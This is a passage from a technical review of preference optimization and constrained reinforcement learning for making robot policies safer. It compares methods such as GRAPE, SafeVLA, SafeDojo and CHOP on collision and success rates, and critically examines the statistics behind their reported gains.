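Offline reinforcement learning improves a policy using recorded behaviour and its rewards, without new attempts during training. DPO uses the same information when a program labels successful rollouts as chosen and failed ones as rejected. It is also derived from a reinforcement-learning objective, which maximizes reward with a KL penalty. In that sense, DPO with these labels is a form of offline reinforcement learning, and "preference" is a misleading name for a label that records only whether the robot finished the task.

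DPO and KL-penalized reinforcement learning still optimize different objectives. When success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, the KL-penalized objective is maximized at a finite preference for success. The DPO loss has no finite optimum here, because a failure is never labeled as preferred to a success. The KL penalty therefore doesn't limit the policy as intended, and training needs a cap on the number of steps or an added regularizer instead.

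DPO also lacks a value function, which many offline methods use to combine parts of different rollouts. If one failed rollout contains a good grasp and another contains a good placement, a value function can learn that the good grasp leads to a state from which the task can be completed. Without a finer score to rank the two rollouts, TPO treats both as failures and learns nothing from them.

Preference optimization and task-reward reinforcement learning can't be compared directly when people judge style, because there is no recorded reward for an offline method to maximize. A user might prefer, for example, that a robot hold a bag of crisps by the edge. Developers must either turn users' comparisons into a reward, as *FDPP* does, or train on them directly with DPO.

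### Choosing between them

PPO is the better choice when a simulator resembles the real task, can detect success automatically, and can run hundreds of thousands of steps. It is especially useful when the robot must learn to recover from its own mistakes, or when chance often decides the outcome. GRPO is worth trying when a value model is hard to train, but it is unlikely to help much if nearly every attempt fails and the reward is given only for success. Training on demonstrations first can help either algorithm. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, 140 demonstrations roughly halved the number of steps PPO needed, without changing its final performance much.

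A preference loss suits a real robot when operators can collect a few dozen corrections but nobody can write a reliable reward or supervise days of trial and error. *FlowPRO*'s results favour a version with an imitation term and a regularizer. Advantage conditioning is a reasonable alternative when labels are plentiful but noisy, because it doesn't push the policy away from actions that may have been harmless. This recommendation is an inference from how the loss works, since *FlowPRO* did not test wrong labels.

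For preferences about how a robot moves, the choice between DPO and PPO with a learned reward depends mainly on whether new rollouts are easy to collect. DPO can train directly on a fixed set of comparisons, while PPO with a learned reward can explore behaviour absent from the original data but may exploit errors in that reward. If the robot must complete the task while keeping a measurable risk below a set limit, constrained reinforcement learning allows that limit to be specified explicitly, which pairwise labels do not.

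## Using preferences to make robots safer

A preference loss contains no term for danger, so it makes a robot safer only if the labels rank dangerous behaviour lower. Suppose two rollouts both put a box into a pot, but one knocks over a vase on the way. If the program marks the other rollout as chosen, training lowers the probability of the movements that hit the vase. Labels that record only success can't have this effect, because they rate both rollouts the same.

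Successful rollouts are often unsafe. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) ran six published navigation policies in simulated buildings under the usual test settings. Depending on the policy, between 39% and 57% of successful runs included contact with a wall or furniture. The policy with the highest success rate also had the largest share of such runs.

### GRAPE's safety version

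Zhang and colleagues made a safety version of GRAPE by changing the cost functions that score each stage. In their example, the robot picks up a grape and drops it into a bowl. The cost is 1 if the hand is not above the grape when it approaches, and a similar rule applies at the bowl. While the hand moves between them, each obstacle adds

$$\max\big(0,\;0.1-\text{distance from the hand to the obstacle}\big).$$

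If the distances are in metres, the cost starts to rise when the hand comes within ten centimetres of an obstacle's keypoint. The function tracks a single point on the hand, so it misses collisions that involve the robot's elbow or an object the robot is carrying. Zhang and colleagues also lowered a threshold on the collision cost, but their formula for the score contains no threshold, so it is unclear how this changed the ranking.

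They trained two other versions for comparison, one for task completion and one for efficiency, which favours short paths.

| | Collisions, robot | Success, robot | Steps, robot | Collisions, simulation | Success, simulation | Steps, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 53.3% | 34.6% | 142 | 66.5% | 27.5% | 73 |
| GRAPE, task completion | 38.6% | 58.5% | 132 | 59.5% | 42.5% | 70 |
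| GRAPE, safety | 29.8% | 54.3% | 146 | 46.0% | 37.0% | 74 |
| GRAPE, efficiency | 58.5% | 51.7% | 126 | 57.5% | 38.5% | 65 |

The headline 37.44% reduction in collisions is the average of two relative reductions compared with supervised fine-tuning, 44% on the robot and 31% in simulation. The collision rate fell by 23 percentage points on the robot and 20.5 in simulation. The safety version still collided in about three in ten attempts on the robot and almost half in simulation.

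Part of the reduction came from preference training in general. On the robot, the version trained for task completion had a collision rate 15 points lower than the fine-tuned policy, perhaps because a more competent robot makes fewer mistakes. Adding the safety costs lowered the collision rate by another 9 points on the robot and 13.5 in simulation, and success was 4 to 5.5 points lower than with the task-completion version. If the simulated rates come from 200 attempts each, as the rounding suggests, the 13.5-point difference in collisions is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in success could be.

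Optimizing for efficiency can work against safety. The efficiency version shortened rollouts by about 11% on average, but on the robot its collision rate was 20 percentage points higher than the task-completion version's and slightly higher than that of the policy before preference training.

Zhang and colleagues define safety as avoiding collisions between the robot and objects, but they don't say what counts as a collision. A robot has to touch the object it picks up, so someone must decide which contacts count, including whether a light brush does. This choice can greatly change the result. For one navigation policy, Pham and colleagues found contact in 41.7% of successful runs when they counted every step that the simulator cut short at an obstacle, but in 6.4% when they counted only steps in which the robot barely moved. The second figure is lower because a robot that slides along a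 wall keeps moving.

In one test, a real robot was told to put a white box into a black pot, with an obstacle between them. The fine-tuned policy failed. The version trained for task completion put the box in the pot but hit the obstacle, while the version trained for safety went around the obstacle and finished the task. This example illustrates the intended difference well, but it is a single selected case and adds little evidence beyond the collision rates.

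### How one score trades a collision for success

In GRAPE's score, success is worth 2 and the cost term at most 0.01, because no cost in the grape example is negative. Take two rollouts that the policy considers equally likely:

| Rollout | Success | Cost term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the task but hits an obstacle | 2 | almost 0 | about 2.00 |
| Fails the task without touching anything | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

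The program selects the rollout with the collision, and training makes that rollout's actions more likely. Zhang and colleagues do not list separate weights for the safety version, so it is hard to explain from the published score why collisions fell as much as they did.

A larger penalty would help, but its size is hard to choose in advance. Suppose a robot can take a direct route with a 90% success rate and a 30% collision rate, or a careful route with a 60% success rate and a 2% collision rate. The score is the success rate minus the penalty times the collision rate.

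| Route | Score with penalty 0.5 | Score with penalty 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Careful | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The preferred route changes at a penalty of about 1.07. A designer who doesn't know these rates can find that number only by trying several penalties. Ranking every rollout with a collision below every clean one would avoid having to choose a penalty, but a robot that never moves would then rank above one that brushes against a cup while completing the task.

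### Setting a limit instead

Constrained reinforcement learning separates the two goals. The designer sets a limit $d$ on the average cost, and training looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that respect it:

$$\max_\theta\; J_r(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\theta)\le d .$$

Here $J_r$ is the expected total reward of a rollout and $J_c$ its expected total cost. The Lagrangian method turns this into a penalty whose size λ changes during training:

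$$\min_\theta\,\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\Big[-J_r(\theta)+\lambda\big(J_c(\theta)-d\big)\Big],\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\alpha\,(\hat J_c-d)\big).$$

$\hat J_c$ is the average cost measured in the latest rollouts, and α is a step size. While this cost exceeds the limit, λ rises, which increases the penalty for collisions. When the cost drops below the limit, λ falls.

In the two-route example, suppose the collision limit is 5% and the starting penalty and α are both 0.5. While the robot takes the direct route, each round adds 0.5 × (0.30 − 0.05) = 0.125 to the penalty. After five rounds the penalty reaches 1.125, and the careful route becomes the better choice. The designer had to specify an acceptable collision rate but did not have to work out the final penalty for collisions.

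But the limit applies to the average across runs. The robot collides in only 2% of runs on the careful route, so a policy that settles at the 5% limit can take the direct route, where the chance of a collision is 30%, in about 11% of runs. Even if every run had the same 5% risk, a robot that performs 50 runs in a day would have only an 8% chance of finishing the day without a collision.

### SafeVLA

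Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, applied this method to a mobile robot that finds and picks up objects. They used 150,000 simulated indoor scenes and deliberately included hazards: tight corners, obstacles that have gone out of view, fragile objects close together, objects balanced on an edge, and dangerous equipment such as a lit stove. Each unsafe step adds a cost of 1. When a violation involves a sequence of steps, such as knocking over an object indirectly, the program assigns the cost to the last step. The Lagrangian printed in the paper leaves out the limit $d$, without which λ would keep growing as long as any cost remained.

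The main baseline is FLaRe, an earlier method that fine-tunes robot policies for task success using reinforcement learning. The comparison also includes FLaRe-RS, a variant that probably subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward, since "RS" seems to stand for reward shaping. Each cell gives the success rate, then the average total cost per rollout.

| Task | FLaRe | FLaRe-RS | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
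| Find an object | 82.2% / 12.4 | 75.0% / 4.8 | 86.5% / 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% / 7.1 | 91.8% / 7.5 | 92.8% / 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5% / 43.4 | 45.0% / 18.2 | 63.7% / 8.1 |

Total cost across the three tasks fell from 62.8 to 10.3, the reported reduction of 83.58%, and average success rose by three percentage points. On the two search tasks, FLaRe-RS had lower costs than FLaRe but succeeded less often, while the constrained policy improved on FLaRe in both respects.

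The longest task still had an average cost of 8.1. That could mean about eight unsafe steps in every rollout, or 810 in one rollout out of a hundred and none in the others. A limit on the mean doesn't distinguish between these very different risks. *SafeVLA* also tests extreme failures, in which the robot may be unable to complete the task at all, and its project page reports a more than 32-fold improvement on those tests.

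### SafeDojo

Teaching a real robot to avoid collisions by trial and error causes collisions. *SafeDojo* (June 2026) therefore trains a VLA inside a video model that predicts what the camera would see after each action. From one starting image, the policy proposes 16 trajectories. One network estimates task success from the predicted frames, and another estimates the probability of touching an obstacle at each step. A trajectory's collision score is the mean of its 16 highest contact probabilities, because averaging over all steps would understate a short collision in a long, otherwise safe movement.

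The method then normalizes rewards and costs separately within the group, as GRPO does with rewards, and combines them:

$$\hat A_i = \hat A_i^{\,r}-\eta\,\hat A_i^{\,c},\qquad \eta\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\eta+0.05\,(\bar c-0.2)\big).$$

Here $\bar c$ is the group's average cost, and η has the same role as λ above.

The test tasks come from SafeLIBERO, a version of LIBERO with an obstacle in each scene. All the methods below started from a version of OpenVLA-OFT that outputs action tokens, after supervised fine-tuning on collision-free demonstrations. A safe success is a task completed without any collision.

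| Method | Success | Safe success | Attempts with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 52.1% | 39.0% | 36% |
| PPO, task reward only | 54.1% | 39.9% | 39% |
| WMPO, a video model with task reward only | 60.6% | 44.9% | 36% |
| SafeVLA's method | 54.3% | 45.0% | 29% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 27% |
| AEGIS, a filter at run time | 32.4% | 28.5% | 19% |

Only the methods with a safety mechanism reduced collisions. SafeDojo's safe success rate was 8 points higher than that of SafeVLA's method, mostly because it completed more tasks, since about 17% of successes included a collision under both. When the obstacles were in positions the policies had not trained on, the two methods had nearly the same safe success rate, 49.6% and 49.5%.

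The difference was larger on a real arm. Each method made ten attempts at each of five tasks with a box in the way. SafeDojo completed 38 of 50 attempts and hit the box in three of those. WoVR, another method that trains in a video model but has no safety cost, completed 33 and hit the box in 22 of them. SafeVLA's method completed 20 and hit the box in two. SafeDojo needed no unsafe data from the real robot because all its examples of collisions came from simulation, 750 for each group of four tasks.

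The experiments give less evidence that the adjustable penalty helps. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates. If the average cost were 0.4, η would rise by just 0.01 per update, so its starting value matters a lot. On one task, safe success was 38% with a starting value of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. In another test on that task, an adjustable η gave 48% safe success and a fixed one 46%. The percentages suggest 50 attempts each, which would make the difference a single attempt. The designer apparently still had to find a good penalty by trial and error.

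The limit also applies to predicted contact in imagined videos. At the end of training on this task, the average predicted cost was 0.10, below the limit of 0.2. *SafeDojo* acknowledges that this does not show that the robot meets the limit in use.

### Ranking, limits and filters

*SafeDojo*'s six baselines include no preference method, and *GRAPE*'s include no constrained one, so it is not known which kind of method reduces collisions more from the same starting policy. A preference ranking records that one rollout was safer than another, but not how often collisions happen or how many are acceptable. The final collision rate depends on β, the preference pairs and the length of training. Unlike a constraint, a preference loss provides no way to set a limit on that rate, such as 5%.

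Setting a cost limit makes that request possible but requires far more data, because the program has to measure the cost again after every change to the policy. *SafeDojo* reports that training with SafeVLA's method on one group of tasks involved 4,282 unsafe simulated trajectories. Preference training can work with far fewer trajectories; GRAPE used 75 on the real robot. A person can also rank rollouts for qualities that are hard to express as a cost, such as whether a robot moves too close to someone's face.

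Neither method stops a dangerous action at the moment the robot is about to take it. *VLSA* (2025), which introduced AEGIS, objects that when safety is learned through reinforcement learning, the robot's behaviour at run time still depends on the policy's probabilities, with no explicit boundary. AEGIS checks each action against the geometry of the scene and changes it if necessary. In *SafeDojo*'s comparison, it had the fewest collisions but also by far the lowest success rate. A filter does not have to reduce success this much. Pham and colleagues' navigation filter blocks forward steps that would probably cause a collision and turns the robot away. Under the usual settings, it left success rates practically unchanged and raised the share of runs that succeeded without contact by 4 to 12 percentage points.

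*ShieldVLA* (2026) makes a similar distinction during training. It estimates the region from which the robot can still stay safe, maximizes the task reward inside that region, and trains the robot to recover when it nears the edge. Across five benchmarks, its safety cost was on average 57% lower than SafeVLA's, and its success rate was 13 points higher.

### Obstacle avoidance on a walking robot

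People can compare dangerous paths without sending a robot down any of them. In *CHOP*, Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2026) used recordings of robots that people steered through public spaces. For each camera image, they drew four possible paths: the recorded one, copies turned to the left and to the right, and one toward the side an annotator thought better. Eight annotators compared the paths in pairs and chose the safer or more appropriate one. Four paths give six pairs, so about 188,000 images produced more than 1.1 million comparisons. Two people judged each image and agreed 79% of the time.

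Both paths in a pair start from the same image, so these labels avoid the mismatched starting states that complicate comparisons of real rollouts. But nobody followed the alternative paths, so the labels reflect what annotators expected to happen. Those expectations could be wrong if, for example, an annotator misses a glass door or doesn't foresee that a person will turn around.

Seneviratne and colleagues used two methods other than DPO. The first trains the policy to imitate the path that won the most comparisons in each image. The second fits a Bradley-Terry reward model to the pairs, excluding those in which an annotator had no preference or judged both paths bad. It then trains the policy to output high-reward paths, with a penalty for moving far from the original policy's path. The reward model ranked 88% of unseen pairs correctly. They applied both methods to three navigation policies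 and compared the results with imitation of the recorded paths.

| Change relative to imitating recorded paths | Imitate the preferred path | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Near-collisions on held-out recordings | −49.7% | −53.1% |
| Collisions and interventions, four-legged robot | −46.4% | −80.1% |
| Goal success, four-legged robot | +28.9 points | +35.6 points |

Choosing a better path to imitate accounts for nearly all of the gain on the recordings, but the learned reward did much better than imitation on the walking robot, which faced fixed and moving obstacles. The learned reward is also trained on comparisons between paths that were not the top choice overall, whereas imitation uses only the top choice. Imitating preferred paths cut near-collisions by 60% for the GNM policy but by only 26% for ViNT.

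### Preferences for driving

*VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026) applies DPO to a model that predicts where a car should go over the next five seconds. The model proposes 12 paths. Gemini 2.5 Pro takes recent camera images and a map of each path, reasons through possible hazards, and picks one of the paths. Pairing that path with each of the others gives 11 preference pairs, in which the picked path is always the chosen example and the other is the rejected one. The training set has 2,037 scenes and the test set has 479.

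Human raters scored three paths in each scene from 0 to 10, and a predicted path's score depends on how well it matches those paths.

| Training | Rater score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 7.29 |
| DPO on Gemini's choices alone | 7.44 |
| Imitation of the best-rated human path | 7.84 |
| Imitation and DPO on human ratings | 8.01 |
| Imitation and DPO on Gemini's choices | 8.16 |

DPO alone helped only a little, and it increased the average distance between the predictions and the path people liked best from 3.1 to 3.8 metres. Combined with imitation, DPO raised the score by 0.32 points, which agrees with *FlowPRO*'s finding that an imitation term matters. Pairs based on Gemini's choices worked better than pairs based on human ratings, but there were also more of them, up to 11 per scene instead of three. The paths Gemini chose scored 7.30, only slightly better than the 7.23 scored by the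 model's own most likely paths.

This evidence measures agreement with raters and can't show whether the model would crash less often, because Xu and colleagues report no collision rate and no car drove the predicted paths. In their example, a pedestrian has almost finished crossing outside a crosswalk. The earlier models hold back, while the DPO model moves ahead more efficiently, as the raters preferred. That may be good driving, but it is less cautious, so a higher preference score does not always mean a larger safety margin.

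### Hazards that have hardly been tested

Nearly all of these experiments count contacts without measuring how hard they were. *SafeDojo*'s labels record only whether the robot touched the obstacle, and the paper lists contact force as something the method misses. Pham and colleagues also don't measure force, speed or damage. A policy could halve its collisions and still become more dangerous if the remaining ones happened at higher speed.

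People are mostly absent from these experiments too. *SafeDojo*'s robot test used a box as the obstacle, and *GRAPE* counts collisions with objects. *CHOP*'s annotators took nearby people into account and its robot met moving obstacles, but that robot was walking to a goal, not moving an arm or handing someone a knife. If a person steps into the robot's path after it has planned an action chunk, a policy that executes the whole chunk before taking a new observation cannot react until the chunk ends.

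Rare events are difficult to learn from and to measure. If a dangerous movement happens once in 1,000 rollouts, a set of 75 rollouts has only about a 7% chance of including one, and a preference loss cannot penalize what is not in the data. *SafeVLA* deliberately places hazards in the training scenes, but this covers only hazards that someone has thought of. Even 50 collision-free attempts are compatible with a true collision rate of about 6%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 collision-free attempts.

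The preference pairs in the robot studies here teach a robot to carry out tasks more safely but not to refuse unsafe instructions, because both behaviours in each pair attempt the task. If someone tells a robot to put a metal bowl in a microwave, it should not act. Pairs in which stopping is preferred to acting could teach this, but they could also make the robot stop during ordinary tasks. Such training would need careful testing, because the language model that Razin and colleagues trained to refuse unsafe requests ended up refusing fewer of them. Researchers have begun to build tests for these gaps, including *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), which concerns the difference between success and safety. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), safety benchmarks have not kept pace with what the models can do.

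## How far the reported gains can be trusted

In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues report that GRAPE increased success on familiar tasks by 51.79%. No success rate rose by 51.79 percentage points. Success went from 28% to 43% in simulation and from 45% to 67.5% on the robot, and the headline figure is the average of the two relative gains:

$$\tfrac12\left[\left(\frac{43}{28}-1\right)+\left(\frac{67.5}{45}-1\right)\right]=\tfrac12\,(53.57\%+50.00\%)=51.79\%.$$

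Relative gains look large when the starting rate is low and small when it is high. Counting failures instead of successes can reverse the impression:

| Result | Success rate | Gain in points | Relative gain in success | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAPE, familiar tasks, simulation | 28% → 43% | 15 | 54% | 21% |
| GRAPE, familiar tasks, robot | 45% → 67.5% | 22.5 | 50% | 41% |
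| *FlowPRO* against DAgger, cosmetics with π0 | 88% → 99% | 11 | 12.5% | 92% |

GRAPE's headline gain of 58.20% on unseen tasks seems to come from the same kind of averaging. Averaging the relative gains within five robot categories and within three simulated ones, then averaging the two results, gives 58.18%. This method gives the most weight to categories where the baseline did worst. On instructions such as "pick up left object", successes rose from 6 to 14 in 30 attempts, a 133% gain. On reworded instructions, they rose from 18 to 20 in 40, an 11% gain. Over all unseen robot tasks together, the success rate rose from 30.4% to 47.7%, or 17 percentage points.

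### Two versions of the same results

The figures also changed between the first version of the paper and the revision:

| Reported improvement over supervised fine-tuning | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Success on familiar tasks | 51.79% | 51.79% |
| Success on unseen tasks | 60.36% | 58.20% |
| Success in SimplerEnv | 13.57% | 46.10% |
| Success in LIBERO | 2.7% | 7.36% |
| Collisions | −44.31% | −37.44% |
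| Length of rollouts | −11.15% | −11.15% |

The SimplerEnv result did not change. Zhang and colleagues first gave the 13.57-point difference between 43.11% and 29.54%, then the relative gain, with a percent sign both times. They rounded the two rates before dividing; without rounding, the relative gain is 45.94%. The LIBERO result did change. Its relative gain of 7.36% corresponds to 5.5 percentage points, about twice the original 2.7 if that figure was also in points.

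Zhang and colleagues give no reason for the revisions. They enlarged the robot test from 28 to 30 tasks, which may account for the small drop on unseen tasks. The change in the collision figure is harder to explain, because the rollout length figure stayed the same. The original 44.31% is close to the 44.05% reduction that the second version reports for the robot alone, so the first figure may have left out the simulation results, but this is a guess.

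### Weak baselines

A gain also depends on how well the baseline performed. In *CrossVLA*, Liu tested OpenVLA and π0.5 on LIBERO before and after DPO. The models' developers had already published success rates for the same test suites.

| LIBERO suite | OpenVLA, published | OpenVLA, Liu's test | OpenVLA after DPO | π0.5, published | π0.5, Liu's test | π0.5 after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
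| Spatial | 84.7% | 72% | 74.7% | 98.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Object | 88.4% | 56% | 76% | 98.2% | 98% | 98% |
| Goal | 79.2% | 70% | 78% | 98.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Long tasks | 53.7% | 53% | 64% | 92.4% | 94% | 94% |
| Average | 76.5% | 62.8% | 73.2% | 96.85% | 98% | 98% |

Liu measured a 10.4-point gain for OpenVLA over the lower baseline, but the trained policy is still 3.3 points below the published average and exceeds the published rate only on the long tasks. One of the baseline figures can't be right as printed, because 50 attempts can't produce a 53% success rate.

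Liu used the published figures for π0.5, so the reported gain of 1.15 points is only the difference between two teams' measurements of π0.5 without preference training.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the OpenVLA developers' LIBERO checkpoints and measured a 74.7% success rate. GRAPE's gain is 5.5 points over that baseline but would be 3.7 points over the published 76.5%. Baselines also vary in SimplerEnv. In *STARE-VLA*, OpenVLA succeeded in 41.7% of attempts before any preference training, nearly matching the 43% that GRAPE reached on familiar tasks after preference training.

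Researchers should test the baseline themselves, since published success rates come from different software, settings and starting positions. If their result falls far below the published one, as it did for OpenVLA on the object suite, they need to find the cause before starting preference training. Otherwise the training may only compensate for a problem in the test set-up.

### Twenty attempts and fifty attempts

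On the real robot, under the training conditions, APO succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts, TPO in 15 and the base policy in 13, according to Xia and colleagues. The Wilson interval shows which true success rates are compatible with such a count. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ attempts, with $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{1}{1+z^2/n}\left(\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}\right).$$

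| Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 13 of 20 | 65% | 43% to 82% |
| 15 of 20 | 75% | 53% to 89% |
| 17 of 20 | 85% | 64% to 95% |
| 28 of 50 | 56% | 42% to 69% |
| 38 of 50 | 76% | 63% to 86% |
| 50 of 50 | 100% | 93% to 100% |

If one policy succeeds in 17 of 20 attempts and another in 15 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in their success rates runs from about −15 to +34 percentage points. Two equally good policies with 32 successes between them would differ by at least two successes 69% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 75% and 85% would require about 250 attempts per policy.

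Fifty attempts give a better estimate of the success rate, but the uncertainty is still large. In Liu's test, a policy with a true success rate of 93% could get a perfect score on a LIBERO suite, so a perfect score cannot show an improvement over the published 98.8%.

GRAPE's robot test had ten attempts per task and only four familiar tasks. Successes on those four rose from 18 to 27. Five of the nine additional successes came from one task, putting corn in a bowl, which went from 2 successes to 7. Without that task, the relative gain on the robot would be 25% instead of 50%. Assuming independent attempts and 50 attempts per simulated task, the headline gain of 51.79% has a 95% interval of roughly 15% to 90%.

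Comparing two policies position by position might have narrowed these intervals without more trials, since Zhang and colleagues placed the objects in the same positions for every model. This comparison counts only the positions where exactly one of the two policies succeeds, which removes much of the variation between easy and hard positions. Readers cannot do this calculation from the published totals.

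### Tasks that resemble each other

More attempts at the same tasks do not show whether a method works on other tasks. GRAPE's SimplerEnv test has 19 tasks, but many are variations on one another, such as a carrot in a different size or the same instruction in other words. Grouped by the object the robot has to move, the gains over supervised fine-tuning are:

| Object | Number of test tasks | Average gain in points |
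|---|---|---|
| Carrot | 6 | 19.3 |
| Spoon | 6 | 5.7 |
| Drink cans | 3 | 8.0 |
| Eggplant | 2 | 15.0 |
| Cubes | 2 | 27.0 |

Treating all 950 attempts as independent gives an average gain from GRAPE of 13.6 points, with a 95% interval of about 9 to 18. Treating the five objects as the sample gives an average of 15 points and an interval of about 4 to 26. The wider interval is more relevant to how much GRAPE would help with a sixth object.

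It is also unclear how new some of the "unseen" tasks were. On the real robot, the supervised demonstrations included pressing buttons and knocking objects over. The preference rollouts covered three button tasks and two knocking tasks, and the test of unseen actions contains the same number of each, plus two towel-folding tasks. Zhang and colleagues explain that they had few buttons, so they created unseen scenarios by adding distracting objects and backgrounds. In simulation, 80 preference trajectories at five per task would come from 16 tasks, but only four tasks count as familiar. Some test variations may therefore have supplied preference data, in which case the results on them measure improvement through practice more than generalization.

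### Training seeds and evaluation seeds

A random seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices. An evaluation seed affects parts of the test, such as the starting positions or the sampling of actions, while a training seed affects the policy through the order of the data and the initial values of any new weights. Repeating a test with other evaluation seeds shows how reliably one trained policy performs, but not whether a second training run would produce an equally good one.

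Liu trained one OpenVLA checkpoint per suite with DoRA and tested it under three evaluation seeds. On the object suite, the policy succeeded in 38 of 50 attempts each time, which Liu takes as ruling out a lucky seed. But even a policy with a fixed 76% success rate would produce three identical counts only about 1% of the time, so the match is mostly a coincidence. The LoRA version, also a single checkpoint, scored 62% under one seed and averaged 75% under the other two. Under the seed Liu also used for the baseline, LoRA's average gain across the four suites was 4.75 points, less than half of DoRA's headline gain.

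*FlowPRO* used three training seeds, and its success rates typically had a standard deviation of about 2.1 points across them. With 100 independent attempts per seed, chance in the test alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2.9 points, so there is no sign that the training seed mattered much. The observed spread may be smaller because the starting positions were more evenly distributed than random ones would be, or because of the formula used for the standard deviation.

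*FlowPRO* also uses a Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which combines several comparisons without mixing easy and hard tasks. For each of the eight combinations of task and base policy, the test calculates how many successes a method would be expected to have if both methods were equally good. It then adds up the differences between the actual and expected counts and compares the total with what chance would produce. Against TPO, the *FlowPRO* loss had 19 more successes than expected (p of about 0.00005), and its odds of success were 2.3 times those of TPO (95% interval 1.5 to 3.6).

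The calculation is cautious in using 100 rollouts per combination, since the experiment seems to have had 300. But it can't account for the choice of data, because all three training seeds used the same corrections. It is also unclear which policy's mistakes the operators corrected after the first round. The paper describes DAgger as using its own policy for the rollouts, but also says that advantage conditioning trained on the same data as the preference method. If later corrections came from rollouts of the preference-trained policy, they would fit its weaknesses better than those of the baselines.

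### When the label is also the test

GRAPE adds 2 to a rollout's score when the robot completes the task, and its main result is the rate of completed tasks. Rewarding completion is a reasonable way to train a robot to complete tasks, but an evaluation that also measures completion can't reveal mistakes in the definition of success.

Reported gains can overstate real improvement when the same success check labels the training preferences and scores the trained policy. Suppose a simulator counts a carrot as placed as soon as it touches the plate, even if it then rolls off. Before training, 30% of attempts truly succeed and another 5% only touch the plate. Preference training rewards both outcomes, and afterwards the shares are 33% and 14%. The reported success rate rises from 35% to 47%, but the true rate rises by only three points. None of the papers shows that this happened. A second measure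 that wasn't used for the labels, such as whether the carrot is still on the plate ten seconds later, would detect it.

Real-robot tests with human judges reduce this risk, but a judge who knows which policy is running may rate the new one more generously. Blind rating, as in the six-person comparison of pushing and pouring, avoids this bias.

### A benchmark near its ceiling

LIBERO leaves little room to measure improvements in the best policies. π0.5 already succeeds in about 97% of attempts, so no method can add more than about three percentage points. Detecting an improvement from 97% to 98% with 80% probability would take around 3,800 attempts per policy, whereas Liu used 200 across the four suites.

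Preference training can improve a policy even when its LIBERO score barely changes. In the NORA-1.5 experiments, it changed LIBERO success by at most half a point, while success on a real arm rose by 13 points in the best version. A LIBERO score can also rise without a useful improvement in the policy, because the benchmark's tasks closely resemble the demonstrations that come with them.

Harder versions of LIBERO leave more room for improvement. *SafeDojo* reports that a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA-OFT completed 52% of tasks on SafeLIBERO, which adds obstacles. OpenVLA-OFT's developers reported 97% on ordinary LIBERO. The two versions of the model had different training data, so the obstacles may not explain the whole gap.

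### Attempts to repeat the results

Other teams have trained policies with TPO, usually as a baseline for their own methods. Their results with TPO vary much more than GRAPE's success would suggest.

| Study and policy | How the pairs arose | Change from the starting policy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, OpenVLA | Own rollouts, ranked by a detailed score | +13.6 |
| *STARE-VLA*, OpenVLA in SimplerEnv | Another policy's rollouts | +2.2 |
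| *STARE-VLA*, π0.5 in SimplerEnv | Preference pairs fixed before training | −3.5 |
| Xia and colleagues, OpenVLA | Segments chosen by the time of a takeover | +1.0 |
| Xia and colleagues, π0-FAST | Segments chosen by the time of a takeover | −16 |

These comparisons reuse GRAPE's TPO loss without the ranking that contributed much of GRAPE's gain, so they do not replicate GRAPE. TPO did better in *FlowPRO*, but with extra terms in the loss. The comparisons are also not neutral, since researchers have more reason to tune their own method than a competitor's. A replication would follow the whole GRAPE procedure on the same tasks, which should be feasible because Zhang and colleagues released their code, models and data.

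*FlowPRO* also lacks an independent replication, since *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* comes from the same laboratories.

### Controls for future studies

The most useful control is a policy trained only to imitate the chosen behaviours, with the same starting point, batches and number of training steps as the preference method. Any advantage the preference method has over this control comes from the rejected behaviours and the rest of the preference loss. *FlowPRO* includes this control twice, as DAgger with the same batch mix in the main comparison and again in the test of the loss terms. In the loss-term test, the odds of success were 3.8 times as high with the full loss as with imitation (95% interval 1.6 to 9.0). For GRAPE, the equivalent would be to imitate the best of the five rollouts for each task.

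Another control is to swap the chosen and rejected labels in a random half of the pairs. The policy then trains on the same behaviours for the same number of steps, but the labels carry no information. If success still rises, something other than the preferences caused it. This would be a good test of Liu's OpenVLA result, where the gain may have come only from the policy choosing tokens less randomly after training.

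Researchers should choose the final checkpoint using tasks outside the test, and repeat the data collection at least once with a different operator. Publishing the outcome and starting position of every attempt would let others make paired comparisons and group similar tasks.

Running 300 rollouts for each combination of method, base policy and task is feasible on real hardware. The main comparison in *FlowPRO* covers five methods, two base policies and four tasks, which makes 12,000 rollouts, or about 110 hours of robot motion at the reported completion times, plus time to reset the objects. Comparing one preference loss with imitation of the chosen behaviours, using one base policy and the same four tasks, would take 2,400 rollouts and about 22 hours of motion.
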